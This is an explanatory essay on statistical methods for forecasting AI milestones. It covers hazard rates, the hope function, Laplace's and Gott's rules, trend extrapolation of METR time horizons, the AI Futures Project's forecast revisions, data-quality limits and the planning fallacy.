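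Suppose a laboratory's model has a monthly rate of 12% for release and 3% for cancellation. The chance of an eventual release is 12/15, or 80%. If the laboratory would announce a cancellation, the chance is still 80% after a year of silence, because neither event has happened yet. If the laboratory would cancel the model without announcing it, the chance falls to 40% after a year of silence, because the model is then about as likely to have been cancelled as to be still in development. Before updating on silence, the forecaster should find out whether the laboratory announces cancellations.

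When two competitors' release rates change differently over time, the odds of who releases first can shift even though neither has released anything. Suppose a laboratory has a constant release rate of 10% a month, and its rival has the same rate but can't release until its new data centre opens in six months. The rival starts with a 27% chance of releasing first. If six months pass without a release, its chance rises to 50%.

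The release could also come before the team has finished preparing. If the reviewers will certainly be ready in three months and the release rate is 15% a month, the release has a 36% chance of coming first. That chance falls to 26% after one month without a release and 14% after two.

### When the event may never happen

In the review team's table, the chance of a release by month 18 fell from 90% to 60% over a year of waiting. People often find it hard to reconcile such a fall with the feeling that, after so long a wait, the event must be close. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows that both can be right.

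The main example is a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the problem by adding two imaginary locked drawers for the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere. This gives ten places, each with a 10% chance of holding the letter. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain, and 8 − i of them are in the desk.

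| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With n drawers and a starting probability L₀, the chance of eventual success after i empty drawers is L₀(n − i)/(n − iL₀), and the chance of finding the item in the next drawer is L₀/(n − iL₀). As i grows, the chance of eventual success falls and the chance for the next drawer rises. A person who starts at 100% stays at 100% until the last drawer. A forecaster who is certain that an AI event will eventually happen is in the same position, and can learn from its not having happened yet only that the date must be later.

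Falk and colleagues gave such problems to 61 students, in some cases replacing the desk with a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 students got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of three probabilities. In about two thirds of the answers, the student kept one of the two chances constant. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" The chapter's explanation is that people treat a probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows.

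*Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests applying the same reasoning to someone who checks every year whether AI has been created, with decades in place of drawers. A forecaster who once gave an 80% chance of success within eight decades, spread evenly, should after four failed decades give 67% to the remaining four, and 17% to the next decade alone, up from 10%. People who still expect AI soon after decades of disappointment may therefore be reasoning correctly, even though critics laugh at them.

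That defence depends on the fixed number of drawers. The chance for the next period rises because the remaining probability is divided among fewer drawers. Suppose instead that a release has a 20% chance of never coming, and otherwise a constant hazard of 20% a month. The chance of a release in the next month starts at 16%. After six quiet months it is 10%, and the chance of an eventual release has dropped from 80% to 51%, so both chances fall. A long wait should make people more alert only if they have some reason, such as a deadline or a nearly finished project, to think that the opportunities for a release are running out.

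### Starting without a precedent

All these updates require a starting distribution. The release dates of a laboratory's first four models help a forecaster build one for the fifth, but many AI forecasts concern events that have never happened.

The oldest method, from Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance that an event will occur in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2) if it has occurred in S of T trials so far. An event that has not occurred in any of ten trials then has a 1 in 12 chance of occurring in the next, instead of zero.

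Outside games of chance, it is often unclear what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want to estimate the probability of another ten years without one. The first counts the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. The second counts each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. The same data give different answers because the two seismologists started with different probabilities for a quiet decade, 1/2 for the first and 1/11 for the second.

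Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to treat time as continuous. If an event has not happened in a period T, the chance that it also fails to happen in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)⁻¹,

whatever the unit. Ten quiet years give a 50% chance of ten more and a 9% chance of the event in the coming year.

The result still depends on when T begins. For AGI, T could be counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, or from 2012, when deep learning took off. As of 2026, the 1956 start gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and the 2012 start gives 42%. Neither estimate takes into account what AI systems can now do.

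The formula also in effect adds one imaginary success to the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this makes the rule too aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. In their example, a calculation without the imaginary success, based on the dates of Chile's last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years. Their summary formula, which includes the imaginary success, would give 77%.

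Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found severe problems with Laplace's rule when it looked for a starting estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. The rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening at the first trial, which is absurd for AGI in the first year of research. The foundation replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability, the number of imaginary successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. The first-trial probability, q, is still a judgement, but the forecaster has to state it. With one imaginary success, the chance that the event happens at the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 1/q). After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1.4% if q is 1/2 and 0.6% if q is 1/100.

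None of this accounts for technological progress. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule treats trials as independent, whereas technology presumably improves and makes AGI more likely each year. Ten failures with weak computers are therefore little evidence about whether an eleventh attempt with a strong one will succeed.

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula by a different argument. If an observer encounters something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of its total duration. In that case, its remaining duration is between one third of its current age and three times that age. Gott applied this in 1969 to the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. More generally, the chance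 that something's remaining duration is at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y), which matches the time-invariant rule for an event that has never happened.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the argument works only as long as the observer doesn't know the age. Half of all things in progress are less than halfway through their existence, but once the observer learns that this particular thing is eight years old, the relevant comparison is with other things that have lasted eight years. The random moment of arrival no longer affects the estimate, and the observer is left with what they already knew about how long such things last. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule implied a 10% chance of a title by 2005, while giving each of about 30 clubs an equal chance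 every year implied 26%. The team won in 2005, which by itself proves little, but the second estimate took into account the number of clubs, an obviously relevant fact that the first left out.

Caves does allow Gott's rule for something with no identifiable time scale, but few AI events qualify. If a laboratory has announced a six-month pause in training and five months have passed, the rule gives a 50% chance that the pause will last at least five more months. A forecaster can make a better estimate by using the announced length, which leaves one month.

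The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this can happen even if nothing about the book becomes more durable. It is enough that its hazard is constant but unknown. If every hazard between 0 and some maximum K is equally likely, the survival function averaged over all of them is

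S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt).

After a while this is close to 1/(Kt), the effective hazard is close to 1/t, and the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed. This happens because a long quiet period is evidence against the high hazards.

A simpler version is often enough for an AI forecast. Suppose the review team thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be nearly finished, with a 30% chance of release per month, or stuck, with a 5% chance. The average monthly hazard is then 17.5%. After six months without a release, the probability that the laboratory is stuck rises to 86% and the average hazard falls to 8.4%, even if nothing at the laboratory has changed.

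Ord also shows that the effect fades if the forecaster is sure that the hazard lies above some minimum. It persists if the hazard grows as a power of time but disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, which may be why very old people don't have ever longer lives ahead of them. Exponential growth is the main reason to distrust the effect for AI capabilities. If the computing power behind AI grows exponentially and the hazard grows with it, AI's failure to pass a test for ten years is poor evidence that it will keep failing for another ten.

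### Conditions that count events

Some triggers depend on several events. A government might act once five companies have models that pass a dangerous-capability test, or once there have been 100 serious incidents. Medical statisticians have experience with such conditions because they often plan to analyze a clinical trial once a certain number of patients have died or become sicker.

The method is to add up chances. The expected number of events by date T is the number so far, plus each remaining patient's chance of an event between now and T, plus the same chance for every patient who has yet to join. If S is the survival function and a patient has gone a time tⱼ without an event, that patient contributes

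(S(tⱼ) − S(tⱼ + u)) / S(tⱼ),

where u is the time from now until T. The predicted date is the T at which the total reaches the required number.

Rufibach (2016), in *Event projection*, describes a prediction made at the drug company Roche. In November 2012, a trial with 1,202 patients had recorded 113 events, and the next analysis was due at 248. The statisticians predicted a cutoff date of 1 March 2014, but the actual cutoff was eight months later, on 1 November 2014.

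The statisticians also calculated a 95% confidence interval. They drew 1,000 random samples from their own patients and re-estimated the survival function and the predicted date for each one. The interval ran from 10 August 2013 to 4 March 2014, so the actual date fell almost eight months outside it. The interval accounted only for the error from having a limited sample of patients. It didn't account for other sources of error, such as patients dropping out of the trial. The interval for the final analysis, at 370 events, was more than twice as wide.

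At first the team gave the managers only a single date, without the interval. Rufibach imagines that if the boss had heard the range, he would have replied, "Fine. Give me the date." About a year after the prediction, with 193 events recorded, it became clear that the date would have to move. The boss suspected sloppy data, but the first data set had contained 3,892 of the 3,895 tumour assessments due by then. The remaining explanations were chance or an unusual number of early events. Rufibach suspects the forecast was so unstable because only a small share of patients, 113 out of 1,202, had an event.

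Forecasts of AI triggers will usually rest on even fewer events. Suppose two of twelve companies have models that pass the government's test, and each of the other ten has a 5% chance per month of joining them. The expected number of companies with passing models reaches five after seven months. But the central 80% interval for the time until the fifth company joins runs from 2.4 to 11.6 months, even if the 5% is known exactly.

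It also assumes that the companies succeed independently, which is doubtful. They hire from the same pool of people, buy the same chips and read the same papers. If one company publishes the missing technique, three others may pass the test within weeks. If the technique is hard to find, all ten may be stuck for years. The range of plausible dates is therefore wider than 2.4 to 11.6 months, and the government should watch for a burst of successes as well as a steady accumulation.

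## Extrapolating a trend to the date it reaches a threshold

Measurements of progress towards the trigger give a forecaster evidence that a count of months without the event leaves out. When a test score has risen steadily for years, the forecaster can fit a trend to it, decide which score would meet the condition, and solve for the date on which the trend reaches that score, called the *threshold crossing*. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will take over AI research rest largely on this method, and until mid-2026 they relied mainly on one measure, METR's time horizon.

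### What a time horizon measures

METR gives AI models software tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, in 80% of its attempts at tasks that take people an hour. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses this definition in turning METR's measure into a forecast. The horizon refers to the time people need, not the time the AI spends working. By Lifland and Jurkovic's reading of METR's data, the models of early 2025 were about five times as fast as people.

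Models complete nearly all tasks that take a person less than a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%. The horizon depends heavily on which percentage is used. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

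The human times are less reliable than they look. METR estimates some of them and bases the rest only on people who finished the task. Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, described an extreme case. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do certain tasks in an hour, and an AI can do 30% of those tasks. The AI's 50% horizon is then below one hour, even though it does far better on them than almost everyone.

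### From a trend to a date

Let H be the current horizon, H* the horizon that would meet the condition, and d the time in which the horizon doubles. The wait is

t = d × log₂(H*/H).

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. To use the formula, the AI Futures Project has to specify the horizon required for its milestone, the *automated coder*. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

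The table applies the formula to Kokotajlo's numbers, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon and counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Wait from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.3 | 5.5 | 68 months |
| 3 years | 12.3 | 4 | 49 months |
| 1 year | 10.7 | 4 | 43 months |

Dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which shortens the wait by 6.3 months at four months per doubling. The faster doubling time shortens it by more than 18 months. The doubling time matters more because an error in it applies to every remaining doubling. If only eight doublings were needed, the same change in doubling time would shorten the wait from 44 months to 32.

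If a forecaster has the current level or the threshold wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date is off by one doubling time, whether the crossing is one year away or ten. For example, requiring 50% reliability instead of 80% at the same length would bring the date forward by about 3.4 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. If the estimated doubling time is 10% too short, however, the predicted wait is also 10% too short, so the error is small for a crossing next year and large for one in the 2030s.

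With Kokotajlo's new inputs, the simple formula gives September 2029, which is later than his published median of mid-2028. His full model assumes that growth will speed up.

### Why the tail is on the late side

Suppose a quantity must double eight more times to meet a condition, and the forecaster expects three doublings a year but would not be surprised by anywhere from one to five.

| Doublings per year | Wait for eight doublings |
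|---|---|
| 1 | 96 months |
| 2 | 48 months |
| 3 | 32 months |
| 4 | 24 months |
| 5 | 19 months |

Suppose a quantity must double eight times to reach a threshold and is expected to double three times a year. At that rate the wait would be 32 months. At four doublings a year it would be 8 months shorter, but at two it would be 16 months longer. At five it would be 13 months shorter, and at one it would be 64 months longer. If all five rates are equally likely, the median wait is 32 months and the mean is 44. The uncertainty about the rate is symmetric, but the wait is the number of doublings divided by the rate, so a drop in the rate lengthens it more than an equal rise shortens it. If growth stops altogether before then, the quantity never reaches the threshold.

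Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder has a long tail of late dates. Lifland and colleagues report his 10th percentile as June 2027, his median as January 2030 and his 90th percentile as October 2070. The early end is about two and a half years before the median, and the late end is about four decades after it. A slower trend would produce such a tail by itself, but Lifland also allows for unknown mistakes in the model.

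Tests with a maximum score need a different curve. Lifland and Jurkovic also extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and counted 1.5 as saturation. They assumed that scores would follow an S-shaped curve and level off at around 2.0, but this ceiling was a guess because nobody had observed it. The predicted date was in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed it by around half a year.

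### Growth that speeds up

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, while in a *superexponential* trend each doubling takes less time than the last. In April 2025, Lifland assigned a 45% probability to a superexponential trend, 45% to an exponential one and 10% to one that slows down. Jurkovic's probabilities were 40%, 50% and 10%. They modelled the superexponential trend by making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

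Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed much more about the threshold. For a *superhuman coder*, a milestone somewhat beyond the automated coder, Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was 10 years (20,000 working hours) and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months (250 working hours). The next table starts from their estimates for March 2025 (a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months) and ignores the rest of their model.

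| Each doubling takes | Wait for 250 hours | Wait for 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 71 months | 168 months |
| The same time | 45 months | 73 months |
| 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, each 10% shorter than the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so AI could by then do tasks of any length, including ones that would take a person a million years.

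The choice of threshold matters much less if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon then shifts the date by only 8 months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time is constant. However, the date now depends on the 10% figure, which is also uncertain. If each doubling took 5% less time instead, the wait for a horizon of 20,000 hours would be 51 months, more than a year longer than at 10%.

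Lifland's main argument for the curve is that AI should eventually beat the best human at essentially every task, however long. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. He also thinks that long tasks resemble each other. A system that can do a 100-year task can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course, so it needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many. The data gave some support, since the doubling time was about 7 months over 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the later figure rests on few data points.

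The argument about infinity has a serious gap, because knowing that AI will one day handle tasks of any length doesn't tell us when the curve will start to bend. Filan raised this problem by asking why it should shoot up in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland agreed that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set it mainly from his intuitions about how hard various jumps would be, and gave some weight to how well the result fitted past data. He felt that relying on the fit was a bit like cheating, because his belief in the curve had not come from the data. His theory also implies that success rates should fall less steeply with task length as models improve, and he said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

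Rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may also explain the faster recent trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons had grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), up from roughly threefold (every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the spending on computing power. Companies can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one. A one-off jump to a steeper line and a curve that keeps bending upwards look alike for a few years, but extrapolating them gives dates that are years apart.

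Lifland has become more confident that growth in the horizon is superexponential. In the group's later model he gives this a probability of about 90%, with a wide range for how strong the effect is. That model also replaces calendar time with *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. This lets him account for factors that slow growth. Investment, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates, so even if the relation between effective compute and horizon held steady, the horizon would grow more slowly over time.

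### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The project's forecasts since April 2025 cover several milestones and come from several people. The table lists each person's median, adjusted for anything they thought the models left out.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | Jurkovic: 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
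| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead: January 2029 |

The year in the title of *AI 2027* doesn't appear in the first row because it was a most likely year, not a median. Lifland and Jurkovic also consulted three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, whose combined median was 2033.

Lifland first revised his forecasts within a month. After feedback in May 2025, he moved the median of his time-horizon model from 2027 to 2029, and that of a second model, which started from RE-Bench, from 2028 to 2030. The group later found that a bug in the second model's code exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress by partly automating research. In the group's example, progress should be 1.87 times as fast once AI has covered half the distance, but the code calculated 3.06. The bug had made that model's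 median about nine months too early.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the modelled date for full coding automation later by three to five years. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence about AI. Lifland's median moved by only about two years, because his earlier median was already later than the old model's. He had suspected the old model contained errors he had not found. The two-year figure slightly understates his change of mind, since it compares his old date for a superhuman coder with his new date for an automated coder, an easier milestone that should come sooner.

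In April 2026 the dates moved earlier by about a year and a half. The group had switched to a new version of METR's test, added three new models, and changed the inputs described above.

By August, Lifland and colleagues had less confidence in time horizons. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1.

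Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The current uplift was far from certain. A METR study had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives a date in the spring of 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. Uncertainty about the current level alone can therefore move the date by two and a half years, even though forecasters usually know the current level better than the slope or the threshold.

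Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from extrapolating horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three.

The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident, so he lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

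### November 2026

The next revision concerned a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

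The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and perhaps 80% of the extra 0.9 was due to AI, which gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7. In Kokotajlo's August model, that speedup had a probability of less than 4%. It came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The group then estimated the date in several ways.

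| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
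| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that AI can improve itself rapidly through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most care. A result to which a model gave a very low probability is evidence against the model, and also some evidence that the measurement is too high. Keeping only the matching runs assumes the measurement is right and leaves a small, unusual set of runs from a model that has just failed. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the runs that matched only the November figure were typically growing faster than the two figures together imply.

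METR's estimate depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3. That would remove most of the surprise, since it is at the top of the range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

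Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further doubts from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. However, automating more research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

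Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. The case for an earlier date is strong even without the February figure, because most of the group's calculations put the date in the second half of 2027 if the recent pace continues without further acceleration. But a date within a year can be right only if the pace has not been overestimated by much.

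### Ege Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

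Erdil attributed the disagreement to the *software-only singularity*, the hypothesis that AI systems can keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, and efficiency rises by many powers of ten before the process runs out, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards, and that present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly.

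Two people can agree on today's trend and still predict dates a decade apart if they disagree about whether progress will speed up. Suppose full automation is 14 years away at the current pace, which puts it near the end of 2040. If progress became ten times as fast after one year, the remaining 13 years of work would take 16 months, and the date would be the spring of 2029. Measuring the current slope can't settle which date is right. Erdil also expects substantial progress soon: by the end of 2027, AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

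Part of the gap may come from differences between the questions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while Erdil's figures come with no such stated condition. "Full automation" is also a higher threshold than an AI researcher.

Erdil has also changed his forecast. On an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast episode in 2025, he expected AGI to take another three decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post whose writer had not listened to the original, attributes his long forecast to the view that acting independently over long periods is a much harder problem than specialised skill. If that view is right, rising scores on well-specified tasks are weak evidence of when the last obstacles will be overcome. His newer median is still about 13 years after the date Kokotajlo thinks most likely for automated AI research.

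### How much the data can support

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. His record runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 62 selected AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights. It isn't a complete list of releases, so the percentages describe only his sample.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every 2026 release in the sample. Any forecast in which the horizon depends on computing power therefore has little data to draw on. A forecaster can plot horizons against release dates instead, but that trend doesn't show how much later the threshold would be reached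 if the growth of computing power halved. Seven systems from a few companies are too few to estimate that delay. The missing data should widen the range of forecast dates, but it doesn't indicate whether the dates should be earlier or later.

Costa also compared METR's Time Horizon 1.0 test with its replacement, version 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. For seven systems measured on both, he fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons and got a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old test therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

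On that estimate, a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old test becomes 4.6 months on the new one without any change in the AI. That is close to the 4.5 months Lifland adopted in April 2026, citing the new version as one reason. The new test may well be better, in which case the old trend was too slow. But the threshold also has to be converted to the new scale. Eight doublings on the old test become 9.6 on the new one, and at 4.6 months each they still take 44 months. Combining the new doubling time with the old eight doublings gives 36 or 37 months, which is about seven months too short.

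Setting a threshold on the right scale is hard even without a change of version. Lifland set a ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder when extrapolating from METR's tasks, which are tidier than real work. He thought a threshold of about six months would be enough on real work. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 20, which is 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time he then used.

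The slope of 1.206 is uncertain. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, and Costa's method treats the old horizons as if METR had measured them without error. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the versions would take about 31 systems measured on both, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the seven. For tests scored in percentages, the slope also depends on the choice of scale. Costa's slope between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro was 0.98 on a scale designed for percentages and 1.98 on a plain logarithmic one.

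Costa's last finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%, came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is as concentrated as if it drew equally on fewer than two sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or human completion times would therefore affect all 52 results at once. Costa doesn't blame METR for this dependence, and he credits its documentation with making his audit possible.

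Averaging several extrapolations improves a forecast less when they share data and assumptions. Suppose five methods each have a typical error of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average of the five dates has a typical error of 5.4 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 11 months. Most of the November 2026 estimates draw on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of them, so their agreement on 2027 deserves less weight than agreement between separate programmes would. Having a second organisation measure the same models with its own tasks would narrow the range of dates more than fitting another curve to METR's data.

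## Why schedules slip, and how to correct an announced date

The review team has an *announced date*, month 6, and whatever it can learn about how accurate such dates have been. It can't extrapolate a trend because it has no measurements of the laboratory's progress. The *slip ratio* is the actual time from announcement to delivery divided by the time announced. If a laboratory promises a model in six months and releases it after eight, the slip ratio is 1.33. A team that knows how slip ratios vary can turn one announced date into a probability of delivery for each month.

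### The planning fallacy

People tend to believe that their own project will go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the *planning fallacy*. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished between what a planner knows about the project at hand and what is known about the outcomes of similar projects. Planners rely mainly on the first, thinking through the steps of their own project without asking how long such projects usually take.

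This approach makes the planned date look safer than it is. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes, no unusual weather and so on. If ten such problems each have an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners who know this may add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they rarely add enough, because they start from their first estimate and stay too close to it.

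Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned the students and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would submit, and also to give one date "if everything went as well as it possibly could" and another if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

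| Prediction | Average days predicted | Average days taken | Students who finished by their predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Most accurate estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

On average, the students took 1.6 times as long as they predicted when asked for their most accurate estimate. Only about half finished by their worst-case date, so that date was closer to a median estimate than a worst case. The worst-case dates were less biased, but some were much too late, so both sets of predictions missed by about 23 days on average. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

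The averages understate the real delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters after the survey, when the researchers stopped collecting records. If all four had submitted on day 240, the average for the whole group would have been 75 days.

A second study covered ordinary tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs. The students were 74% certain, on average, of finishing their academic projects by the predicted time, but only 37% were done by then. On average, students with an external deadline predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, with the deadline 12.9 days away. The actual times closely followed the deadlines, while the predictions hardly did. If the laboratory has to show its model at a conference in month 9, the conference date may therefore be a better guide than the announced month 6.

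### Four explanations

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the bias to planners neglecting past cases. In a third study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 7% about past experience and 3% about possible problems. But students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past. Remembering earlier delays may not help unless people also apply them to the new prediction. In a fourth study, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to make that connection.

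Another explanation is optimism, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes as self-deception. People want to finish early, and they blame past delays on circumstances they don't expect to recur. Optimism and neglect are hard to separate because a person who wants an early date has a reason to ignore the evidence against it. Outsiders have less reason to ignore it, and in a fifth study they made the opposite mistake, overestimating how long other people would take. The review team is also an outsider, so it shouldn't assume that a later forecast is always more realistic.

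The date may also be deliberately too early. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of large projects understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval and funding. He reasons that honest errors should average out to about zero and shrink as methods improve, but the errors in cost forecasts for transport projects had done neither over 70 years. An AI laboratory might likewise announce an early date to attract investors or discourage a competitor. Deceit may make schedules worse, but they can slip without it. The thesis students had no funding to win, and in the second study, telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference to the bias.

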